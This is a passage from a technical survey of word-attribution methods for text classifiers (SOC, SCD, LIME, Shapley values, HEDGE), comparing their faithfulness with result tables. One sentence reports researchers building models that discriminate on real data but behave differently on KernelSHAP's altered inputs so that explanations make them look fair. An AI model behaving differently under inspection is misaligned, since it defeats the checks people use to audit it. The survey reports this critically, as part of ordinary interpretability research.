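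Context independence is also only approximate when $N$ is smaller than the sentence. The words outside the window stay in place and affect both the classifier and the choice of replacements. This can bring back the problem of redundant evidence. If a review contains "awful" and "terrible" side by side, SOC will often replace "terrible" while it scores "awful", so the score can reflect the effect of "awful" that occlusion misses. If "terrible" is outside the window, it stays in every sample and the score of "awful" may remain near zero. For long texts, Jin and colleagues suggest replacing the occlusion step with Shapley values.

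### Sampling inside the network

Jin and colleagues also repaired contextual decomposition directly. Their second method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), uses the same sampled neighbours but averages at each activation function instead of at the output. The analyst runs the network on each altered sentence and records the input $h$ to every activation function. The phrase's part is then

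$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\right].$$

In the example with $\beta = 2$, suppose the samples produce $\gamma$ values of 1, −1 and −3. Since $h = \beta + \gamma$, the differences are 2, 1 and 0, which average to 1. The phrase gets this value whichever of the three contexts it originally came from, whereas contextual decomposition gave it 2 in one context and 1 in another.

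SCD needs the network's internal values and special rules for different architectures. In transformers, for example, it doesn't split the softmax, and it ignores the effect of short phrases on the steps that rescale each layer's values. SOC needs only the classifier's output, so it is much easier to apply to a new model.

### How closely the scores match word and phrase sentiment

Jin and colleagues explained predictions from a one-layer LSTM and a BERT classifier on each of three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, with human sentiment ratings for every phrase in each sentence's grammatical tree. Yelp contains customer reviews. In TACRED, the model identifies how two things named in a sentence are related, for example that two people are siblings.

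They judged the word scores by their correlation with the weights of a linear model, which gives every word one fixed weight wherever it appears. For phrases, they used the correlation with the human ratings in SST-2, which they had kept out of the classifiers' training. Higher is better for both:

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.2229 | 0.4081 | 0.6489 | 0.4899 |
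| Direct Feed | 0.2005 | 0.4889 | 0.6798 | 0.5588 |
| GradSHAP | 0.5073 | 0.5991 | 0.7024 | 0.5402 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.2334 | 0.3068 | 0.6231 | 0.4727 |
| ACD | 0.3053 | 0.3698 | 0.2495 | 0.1856 |
| Statistic | 0.5223 | 0.4741 | 0.7271 | 0.4959 |
| SCD | 0.5481 | 0.6015 | 0.7151 | 0.5664 |
| SOC | 0.6265 | 0.6628 | 0.7226 | 0.5649 |

Direct Feed runs the model on the phrase alone and uses the output as the score. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with ideas from Shapley values. Statistic estimates the phrase's context-independent importance from training sentences that contain it, without a language model.

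SOC has a clear lead with BERT but hardly any with the LSTM, where Direct Feed comes within 0.01 of it on phrases. The other two datasets, which have only word scores, are less favourable:

| Method | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | TACRED, BERT | TACRED, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.3781 | 0.6935 | 0.7646 | 0.5756 |
| Direct Feed | 0.3875 | 0.7905 | 0.1986 | 0.5771 |
| GradSHAP | 0.5791 | 0.7388 | 0.2965 | 0.6651 |
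| Contextual decomposition | 0.2645 | 0.7451 | 0.0052 | 0.6508 |
| ACD | 0.3010 | 0.5024 | 0.2027 | 0.0291 |
| Statistic | 0.7294 | 0.9094 | 0.5324 | 0.7662 |
| SCD | 0.7180 | 0.7793 | 0.7980 | 0.6823 |
| SOC | 0.6971 | 0.7683 | 0.7982 | 0.7354 |

Statistic scores best in four of the eight comparisons, including three of these. On Yelp with the LSTM, it scores far higher than SOC, and even Direct Feed beats SOC. On TACRED with BERT, plain occlusion is only 0.03 behind SOC, while GradSHAP scores poorly. Sampling helps most clearly with phrases, where Statistic often has no training examples to average.

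Jin and colleagues say their algorithms consistently outperform the alternatives. This is too strong for SOC and SCD alone, but the best method in every comparison averaged over contexts, either from a language model or from real sentences.

Direct Feed is simple and sometimes competitive, so Jin and colleagues tested whether it can be misled. They trained another LSTM on the ordinary sentences plus isolated words with reversed labels. It was as accurate as the original, but the correlations for Direct Feed fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. A model's output for an isolated word can therefore be a poor guide to that word's effect in a sentence.

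This is also a problem for ArchAttribute, a later method that *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) compares with SOC and SCD. ArchAttribute runs the model on the chosen words with the rest blanked out, then subtracts the model's output for an empty input. Tsang and colleagues object that SOC's scores don't add up to the model's output, and report that ArchAttribute agrees better with human labels. But its scores are nearly the same as Direct Feed's, so it would probably also give misleading scores for a model trained on reversed words.

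Jin and colleagues also varied SOC's settings on SST-2. The correlations rose with the number of samples and with the window size, but the effect of window size levelled off, probably because distant words seldom interact with the phrase. Padding the neighbours instead of resampling them gave much lower correlations at the same window size. This fits the evidence from LIME that realistic replacements help most when a method removes many words at once.

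Finally, people ranked explanations by how much each made them want to trust the model. For BERT on SST-2, they ranked SOC significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, they ranked SCD first, significantly above contextual decomposition and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶). Neither ranking included ordinary occlusion.

The trees show some of what people may have liked. In one negative review, SOC marked "a breath of fresh air" as a positive phrase within a negative sentence. In another, only SOC and SCD showed the contrast that "but" introduced, while contextual decomposition and GradSHAP missed it.

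When no grammatical tree is available, an algorithm from the ACD work can build one by merging words into larger groups. Phrases that score above a chosen threshold then serve as rough classification rules. In TACRED, one such rule is that "chief engineer of the" followed by an organisation's name indicates that someone is one of its top members. Context-independent scores suit these rules well, since the rules should hold in more than one sentence.

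### What the correlations measure

These results are weak evidence of faithfulness. BERT may have learned something different about a word than the linear model did, and a faithful score for that word would then lower the correlation. Comparisons with human sentiment ratings have the same problem.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a model can reason very differently from people. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would give the question little importance, although people could hardly answer without it. Ju and colleagues criticize the use of human annotations as a standard for explanations, explicitly including the sentiment labels in SST-2.

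The test is also biased towards SOC because a linear model's weight for a word is context-independent: it is the same in every sentence. Occlusion's −1.5 for "interesting" correctly describes the word's effect after "not", but it lowers the correlation because the linear weight is positive. The test therefore mainly shows that SOC is better at estimating the kind of score that Jin and colleagues set out to measure.

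Averaging each method's scores over all 2,210 test sentences did not close the gap. Occlusion's correlation for words with BERT rose only from 0.2229 to 0.2947, while SOC's was 0.6282. The test is inconclusive, though, because many words probably appear in only a few test sentences, which leaves few scores to average.

The human ranking measures plausibility. Trust is also an odd goal for an explanation, because if a model relies on the wrong words, a faithful explanation should make people trust the model less.

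SOC samples likely words for the phrase's neighbours, but like occlusion, it still replaces the phrase itself with padding tokens. If the phrase is long, most of the input may be padding, and the score could partly reflect how the model handles unfamiliar input. Jin and colleagues suggest replacing the phrase with sampled words too, but they found no evidence that this improves the results.

### Average importance and importance in one sentence

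Even a perfect estimate of average importance may not explain a particular prediction. For example, an average score of +1.5 for "interesting" does little to explain why a model rated "not interesting" as negative.

Jin and colleagues accept that SOC's scores describe the model's general behaviour, but argue that the scores can still explain a single prediction once the tree combines them. The word scores show what each word usually contributes, and the phrase scores show where the combination changed the result. Jin and colleagues also say that analysts can use SOC alongside methods that explain one input at a time.

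This seems right for the full tree. It is much less convincing when an analyst uses only the word scores, because those scores don't show how the words combined.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, provide an example from a real classifier. BERT wrongly labelled "Ann is in the kitchen" as misogynous, with a probability of 0.53. They compared SOC's word scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to one, with the effect of erasing each word:

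| Word | Change in probability when erased | SOC score |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | −0.40 | 0.28 |
| "is" | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| "in" | +0.13 | −0.06 |
| "the" | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| "kitchen" | −0.24 | 0.07 |

Both erasure and SOC rank "Ann" as the most important word. Erasing "kitchen" had the second-largest effect, but SOC scored it below "the". This may be because the classifier reacts to "kitchen" mainly when a woman's name is nearby, an effect that shrinks once SOC replaces the name. When Attanasio and colleagues changed "Ann" to "David", the probability fell to 0.14. The erasure figures are also an imperfect standard, because erasing "kitchen" leaves an unfinished sentence, "Ann is in the".

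Attanasio and colleagues conclude that SOC's explanations are plausible and faithful. Their evidence is individual examples like this one, and they judge faithfulness by comparison with ordinary occlusion. The examples show that SOC often finds the most important word, but they are too few to show how often it ranks the other words correctly.

### Training hate-speech classifiers with SOC

Average importance is the right measure for studying a model's general behaviour. Two of SOC's developers, Jin and Ren, used it this way in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy et al., 2020), which studied classifiers that reacted to words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" even in harmless sentences. Their BERT classifier labelled a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech.

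They first averaged SOC scores over posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Names of groups and religions ranked near the top. So did "nitrous", probably because BERT splits the word into pieces and one of them also appears in a slur.

They then used the scores to train a better classifier. To the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}'$, they added a penalty for every word $w$ in the input $x$ that belongs to a list $S$ of group names:

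$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the SOC scores of group names towards zero. The penalty works with backpropagation because SOC scores are differences between model outputs, which have derivatives. Training used five samples and a window of five words to save time. An epoch, one pass through the training data, still took about 20 minutes, compared with 5 minutes without the penalty.

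They compared this with deleting the group names from all the data and with penalising ordinary occlusion scores. One test measured how well each classifier detected hate speech, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The other measured accuracy on *New York Times* articles that mention the groups and, apart from quotations, contain no hate speech. They trained on posts from Gab and, separately, on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. These are averages over ten runs:

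| Training | Gab, F1 | Gab, news accuracy | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

On the Gab data, the stronger SOC penalty removed more than half of the false alarms on news articles and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the group names reduced false alarms by a similar amount but lowered F1 by more than four points. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the SOC penalty still lets the classifier use a group name together with its context, since it penalises only the name's average effect.

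The evidence that SOC works better than occlusion here is weak. At about the same news accuracy, the SOC penalty gave an F1 score 2.5 points higher than the occlusion penalty on Gab and 1.2 points higher on Stormfront, but individual runs typically varied by more than this. The paper also reports only one strength for the occlusion penalty. The evidence for penalising either kind of score is stronger, because the news articles test the classifier's behaviour directly.

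Kennedy and colleagues also report that, after training, SOC ranks group names lower and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" higher. The drop for group names is not very informative by itself, because training penalised those same scores.

### Words that aren't next to each other

SOC scores unbroken phrases, and its trees join only neighbouring ones. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) notes that SOC and SCD don't detect which words interact and don't apply to arbitrary sets of words. They therefore can't score a combination such as "neither" and "nor" unless the phrase includes everything between them.

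*A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this restriction doesn't suit transformers, whose attention connects distant words as directly as neighbouring ones. In one of its examples, a model has to connect "has a" in one sentence with "available" in another to judge whether the second follows from the first.

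Their method can merge any two groups of words. It measures how much removing one group changes the attribution score of the other. With $A(g)$ for the score of group $g$, and $A_{-h}(g)$ for its score after removing group $h$, the strength of the interaction is

$$\left|A(g) - A_{-h}(g)\right| + \left|A(h) - A_{-g}(h)\right|.$$

In "not interesting", occlusion scores "interesting" at −1.5 with "not" present and +2 without it, a change of 3.5. The score of "not" also changes by 3.5, from −4 with "interesting" present to −0.5 without it. The interaction strength is the sum of the two changes, 7. The method merges the two groups of words with the strongest interaction and repeats this until one group contains every word. It works with any attribution method that can score the groups.

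Ju and colleagues compared explanation methods on BERT classifiers for film reviews and textual entailment. They measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell after removing the 10% or 20% of words that each method ranked highest. The average drop was 52.5 points for plain occlusion, 63.6 for their tree built from occlusion scores and 47.9 for ACD. They didn't include SOC.

A version of their method that could merge only neighbouring groups did worse than the unrestricted one on both datasets, which supports their objection, but it still did better than occlusion without a tree. On film reviews, even merging groups at random helped slightly, so part of the gain may come from removing words in groups. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this test favours methods that erase words. The unrestricted version's explanations are also harder to read, because its trees can group words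 that are scattered across the sentence.

Newer methods try to reduce the time it takes to search for interactions. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines each word's occlusion score with grammatical and semantic information from BERT's internal values. It built a tree for a Yelp review in 2.2 seconds, compared with 16.2 seconds for Ju and colleagues' occlusion version. Chen, Li and colleagues also describe their method as twice as fast as SOC.

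They also report much better results on the removal test. On film reviews, deleting the top words lowered the probability by an average of 0.328 with their scores and 0.110 with SOC's. However, their scores consist largely of occlusion scores, which gives them an advantage when the test deletes words. The results for competing methods also look surprisingly low. Deleting the top 10% of words with Ju and colleagues' occlusion version lowered the probability by 0.062 in this test, but by 0.429 in Ju and colleagues' own paper, which used a different set of film reviews.

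In *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) present HETSG, a method that avoids checking every interaction. It first finds an important position in the text, then determines the direction of the interaction from there. On six datasets and three models, HETSG was faster than every method they compared it with, and they describe the quality of its explanations as competitive.

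Simpler methods are still easier to find in general-purpose software. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining transformers, offers four removal-based methods, including plain occlusion but not SOC.

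## Removing many words at once: LIME, Shapley values and interactions

Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it can't show what happens when several words are missing together. It therefore misses redundant evidence, such as "awful" and "terrible" in the same review.

Negation causes a similar problem, since the effect of "interesting" depends on whether "not" is present. In both cases the words interact, meaning that one word's effect depends on the other. To account for this, a method has to run the model on different subsets of the words and combine the results.

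### LIME: fitting a simple model to random deletions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a linear surrogate model to the large model's outputs on altered versions of one text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure for text:

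1. List the distinct words in the text. If "good" appears ten times, LIME treats all ten as one unit.
2. Choose at random how many distinct words to remove, from one to all of them, then choose the words at random.
3. Run the model on the remaining text and record the probability of the label.
4. Repeat this to get 5,000 altered texts.
5. Give each altered text a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
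6. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

If a share $t$ of the distinct words is missing, the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The width $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. At the default of 0.25, a text missing 10% of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has a weight of 0.50, and one missing 90% has a weight of 0.02. The neighborhood that LIME treats as local is therefore quite broad.

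With $y_k$ for the model's output on altered text $k$, and $z_{kj}$ equal to 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k \Big(y_k - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{kj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

The last term penalizes large coefficients, but it has little effect with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a fixed number of words so that people can read it.

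The width can change even the sign of a word's score. In the invented example, the sentiment score was 0 with no words, +2 for "interesting", −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "not interesting". Suppose an analyst fits the linear model to each of these four inputs once, without the penalty. LIME's default weights are 1 for the full phrase, 0.50 for each single word and 0.0003 for the empty input. The empty input hardly affects the fit, so the scores are about −1.5 for "interesting" and −4 for "not", the same as with occlusion. With equal weights, they are +0.25 and −2.25.

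Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar change of sign in a real document, where the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. But they also proved that, with enough samples, LIME gives high scores to the words that determine the output of a simple decision tree. For a linear model, a word's score is approximately its coefficient times its value in the input.

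Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regression models and decision trees that they had trained to use at most ten words from any product review, so they knew which words were important. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. A method that removed the most influential word at each step did much worse on the decision trees, because changing one word often had no effect. This is good evidence for removing several words at once, but these classifiers ignore word order and grammar, so random deletions can't disrupt them in the way they might disrupt BERT.

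LIME also exposed a bad classifier. The model separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data, but LIME's explanations highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

LIME is still popular, although *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that its results are unstable between runs. ContextCite, a newer method for large language models, also fits a linear surrogate, but usually scores whole sentences of the prompt.

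### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. In an explanation, the words are the members and the model's output is what they earn together. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the words in $S$ are present, $N$ for the full set of words and $n$ for their number, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

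The bracket is the effect of adding word $i$ to $S$. Words can be added to an empty input in any order, and the fraction is the share of these orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. Whatever the order, each word keeps its original place in the sentence.

"Not interesting" has only two orders:

| Word added first | Effect of "interesting" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "interesting" | 2 − 0 = +2 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
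| "not" | −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |
| Average | +0.25 | −2.25 |

The averages add up to −2, the score of the whole phrase. The Shapley value also solves the problem with redundant evidence. In the review with "awful" and "terrible", "awful" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.10 to 0.97 if it is added first, but only from 0.97 to 0.99 if it is added second. Its score is the average of these increases, 0.87 and 0.02, which is 0.445. "Terrible" gets the same score, so together they account for the full change of 0.89.

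### Estimating Shapley values

A 20-word sentence has more than a million subsets, so analysts usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. In permutation sampling, the analyst draws a random order, adds the words one at a time and records how much each changes the output. A word's average change over many orders approaches its Shapley value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this approach for general classifiers and filled in missing features with random values. For text, analysts usually replace missing words with a padding token.

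Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a linear surrogate can also produce Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives an input with $s$ of its $n$ words present the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty input and the full input, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. In the two-word example, the scores must therefore add up to −2. Each single word has a weight of one half, so KernelSHAP minimises

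$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2-\phi_{\text{interesting}})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5-\phi_{\text{not}})^2.$$

The solution is again +0.25 and −2.25. LIME gives an input less weight as more words are removed, but KernelSHAP gives an input with only one word left the same weight as an input with only one word removed.

In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy. With text, the estimates can vary greatly between random draws. Yang, Yin and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the scores directly (*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, 2023).

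### Using only nearby words

Another way to save computation is to assume that words interact mainly with their neighbours. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, proposed two methods based on this assumption. They use the example "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." "Not" has little sentiment by itself, and its effect depends mostly on "heartwarming" and "entertaining".

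For each word, L-Shapley (local Shapley) applies the Shapley formula only to that word and the $k$ words on either side. This takes about $2^{2k}n$ model runs for $n$ words. With $k = 1$, a 20-word sentence needs about 80 runs.

C-Shapley (connected Shapley) uses only unbroken phrases that contain the word. It would test "not heartwarming" but skip "It not heartwarming", which rarely appears in real text. The number of runs grows with $k^2n$, so C-Shapley can cover a wider neighbourhood with the same number of runs.

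If a word's dependence on distant words is at most $\varepsilon$ once the nearby words are known, the expected error is at most $4\varepsilon$ for L-Shapley and $6\varepsilon$ for C-Shapley. These bounds are of little help for a pair such as "neither" and "nor", which can depend on each other across a long gap.

The researchers compared the methods on three text classifiers, allowing each method four model runs per word. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, both new methods beat the others on news articles, and C-Shapley did best by a large margin on questions and answers from Yahoo. The test replaced the top-scored words with padding, as all the methods did, so the choice of replacement favoured none of them. The results mainly show that the new methods work well with few runs. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP would become more accurate with more runs.

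The formulas also replace every word outside the chosen subset with padding. With one neighbour on each side, L-Shapley therefore runs the model on at most three words at a time, from film reviews that average 326 words. C-Shapley avoids unnatural combinations of neighbouring words, but its inputs are still isolated fragments.

### What a single score per word hides

An interaction is the part of a phrase's effect that remains after subtracting the effects of its parts. For two words $a$ and $b$, it is

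$$I(a,b) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\{\}).$$

In the invented example, the two words have separate scores of +2 and −0.5, which add up to +1.5. The phrase scores −2, so the interaction is −2 − 1.5 = −3.5. "Awful" and "terrible" also have a negative interaction, 0.99 − 0.97 − 0.97 + 0.10 = −0.85, because the second word adds almost nothing when the first is already there.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko extend this definition to larger groups by subtracting the contributions of all the smaller groups inside them. They show that the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members. "Interesting" gets its separate effect of +2 plus half of −3.5, which is +0.25. "Not" gets its separate effect of −0.5 plus the other half, which is −2.25. They argue that equal shares are justified because the interaction would not exist if any member were missing.

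However, the final scores don't show whether the words interacted. A different model could score "interesting" at +0.25 and "not" at −2.25, and add them to get −2 for the phrase. Its Shapley values would be identical, although it doesn't account for negation. A linear surrogate has the same limitation. When all four inputs are weighted equally, the best linear fit to the original invented model misses each output by 0.875.

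A 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs and over a million larger groups, so listing every interaction isn't practical and an explanation can include only some of them. SPEX, a newer method, searches long prompts for a small number of important interactions, while HEDGE arranges phrases in a tree.

### HEDGE: splitting a sentence where the interaction is weakest

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, introduced HEDGE, short for hierarchical explanation via divisive generation. It starts with the whole text and splits it into smaller pieces:

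1. For every possible split of every current piece, calculate the interaction between the two parts.
2. Make the split with the lowest interaction.
3. Score the two new pieces.
4. Repeat until only single words remain.

The interaction between two parts can depend on the surrounding text, so HEDGE averages it over different combinations of neighbouring pieces. With $a$ and $b$ for the two parts, $M$ for the total number of pieces considered and $R$ for the neighbours, the interaction score is

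$$\sum_{S \subseteq R} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\left[v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\}) + v(S)\right].$$

This is the Shapley interaction index. Here, $v$ is the probability of the predicted label, and padding replaces all missing words. Chen, Zheng and Ji considered two neighbouring pieces in their experiments.

In one example, BERT correctly classified a film review as positive, and HEDGE separated out the phrase "not a bad" in its first step. An LSTM classified the same review as negative, and HEDGE's tree for the LSTM showed that it had missed the interaction between "not" and "bad".

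The formula chooses the lowest value, even if it is negative, rather than the value closest to zero. If the predicted label is "negative", the words in "not interesting" have a positive interaction and tend to stay together. But "awful" and "terrible" have a strongly negative interaction, so the formula would separate them early. HEDGE is therefore better at finding words that reinforce each other than at finding redundant evidence.

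HEDGE scores a piece by running the model on that piece alone and subtracting the highest output for any other label from the output for the predicted label. This is close to Direct Feed, which Jin and colleagues showed can give misleading scores when a model treats isolated words differently from words in sentences.

Chen, Zheng and Ji tested the word scores by deleting the top 20% of words and measuring the average drop in the probability of the predicted label. Higher is better:

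| Method | Short reviews, LSTM | Short reviews, BERT | Long reviews, LSTM | Long reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.060 |
| L-Shapley | 0.431 | 0.435 | 0.637 | 0.347 |
| C-Shapley | 0.423 | 0.410 | 0.629 | 0.331 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.223 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.355 |
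| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.411 |

HEDGE has the highest score in every column, but this test doesn't evaluate its trees. It uses only the scores of single words, which HEDGE gets by running the model on each word alone, so the interactions don't affect those scores.

Occlusion does about as well as permutation sampling on short reviews, but permutation sampling and LIME do much better on long reviews with the LSTM. This fits the expectation that long texts contain more redundant evidence, although permutation sampling has only a small advantage with BERT. Occlusion even beats HEDGE when the test removes only a few words, probably because such a test closely matches how occlusion calculates its scores.

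LIME's results with BERT are surprisingly low. In *Double Trouble*, which also used a BERT classifier, LIME agreed with human annotations on film reviews slightly better than deletion did. Agreement with annotations is a different kind of test, but the result suggests that LIME can find relevant words in BERT's inputs and that the settings may explain part of its poor result here.

A separate test examines the phrases by scattering the words of the highest-scoring phrase at random through the rest of the text and measuring the drop in probability. With the LSTM, the drop on short reviews was 0.020 for HEDGE and 0.015 for ACD, and on long reviews it was 0.050 for HEDGE and 0.038 for ACD. HEDGE's drops were larger with BERT, at 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on long ones, but there were no ACD results for BERT to compare them with. This is weak evidence for HEDGE, because the differences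 between the methods are small and scattering a longer phrase disturbs more of the text.

Nine people also tried to guess the LSTM's prediction from the top-scored feature in each of 100 reviews. They matched it 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with occlusion and 56% with KernelSHAP. HEDGE could show phrases of up to five words, which were probably easier to guess from than single words.

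### The price of removing many words

Removing many words makes the input much less natural than removing one. On the reading comprehension task in *Double Trouble*, LIME's deletions lowered accuracy by 17.9 points, compared with 1.1 for a single deletion. Some of this drop comes from lost information, which LIME is meant to measure. But LIME improved when it used BERT's replacements instead of deletions, which suggests that unnatural input causes part of the problem.

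Shapley values depend on such inputs even more than LIME does. They give equal weight to every number of other words left in the sentence, from none to all, so on average half of the other words are missing. Occlusion compares the full sentence with the sentence without one word, and in a 20-word sentence this comparison accounts for only a twentieth of the word's Shapley value.

Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley scores partly reflect how a model behaves on inputs it never learned to handle. They cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on KernelSHAP's altered inputs, so the explanations made the models look fair.

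To discover that "awful" matters in a review with five other harsh words, an analyst has to remove most or all of the other five as well. Replacing them with realistic words makes the input more natural, but a replacement such as "bad" would restore the redundant evidence.

### The case for averaging, and what it leaves open

The main defence of the Shapley value is that it is the only way of dividing the output that satisfies four axioms:

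- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full input and the empty input.
- **Symmetry:** two words that have the same effect in every subset get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a word that never changes the output gets a score of zero.
- **Additivity:** the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

These are sensible requirements for dividing a total. Occlusion violates the efficiency axiom because its scores for "not interesting" add up to −5.5 instead of −2. Lundberg and Lee prove a similar result using a consistency condition. If a model changes so that a word's effect grows or stays the same in every subset, the word's score must not fall.

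They also compared Shapley values with people's judgements. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. When a patient has both symptoms, Shapley values give each a score of 1. People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME. But people had to divide credit for the total, which is what Shapley values are designed to do.

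Someone reading an explanation may have a different question. For "interesting" in the invented example, the possible answers include:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How does the model rate the word alone? | +2 |
| What does the word add to this phrase? | −1.5 |
| What is its share of the total under the four axioms? | +0.25 |

None of these scores is wrong, but no single experiment gives +0.25, because adding "interesting" changes the output by either +2 or −1.5. Kumar and colleagues argue more generally that dividing a total does not match what people want from explanations. This seems right for someone who wants to know how editing the text would change the output, which occlusion measures directly. The axioms are still a good reason to use Shapley values when the scores need to add up.

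The axioms also don't determine how to remove a word. Lundberg and Lee define their scores using values for the missing features that are likely given the remaining ones. KernelSHAP treats the features as independent to make the calculation practical. The axioms hold for either choice, or for replacing words with padding, but the scores can differ.

They also don't determine what counts as a word. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature can change the scores of all the others, even if the model's behaviour on real data stays the same. Splitting a word into tokens can have a similar effect. Suppose either "awful" or "terrible" is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If "terrible" becomes two tokens and the model recognises it from either one, the score of "awful" falls to 1/3. If the model needs both tokens, the score of "awful" rises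 to 2/3.

Some critics reject Shapley values altogether. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant feature can get a higher score than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes such errors partly to averaging over subsets that should not count, and calls the approach fundamentally flawed. That conclusion is too strong for text classifiers, because the proof does not show how often misleading cases occur in trained language models.

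## Training models on masked text and searching for explanations directly

Realistic replacements make an altered input resemble the text the model was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, proposed instead to train the model on text with missing words, so that such inputs are no longer unusual for it. They also searched directly for the sets of words that do best on faithfulness tests, rather than scoring words one by one.

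### What a score owes to chance

Hooker and colleagues objected that an unfamiliar input can lower a model's accuracy by itself. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model, because the analyst replaced the words and the output changed, so the replacement clearly caused the change. They object instead that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on accidents of training, such as the random initial weights.

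Their example is a BERT classifier that rates single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, an input that was absent from the classifier's sentiment training data. Suppose two training runs both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the lone mask token gets 0.50 in one run and 0.90 in the other, "great" scores 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word. This case is extreme, and the effect is probably smaller when most of a sentence remains. But LIME, Shapley values and the sufficiency test all sometimes remove most of the text.

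### Training on text with gaps

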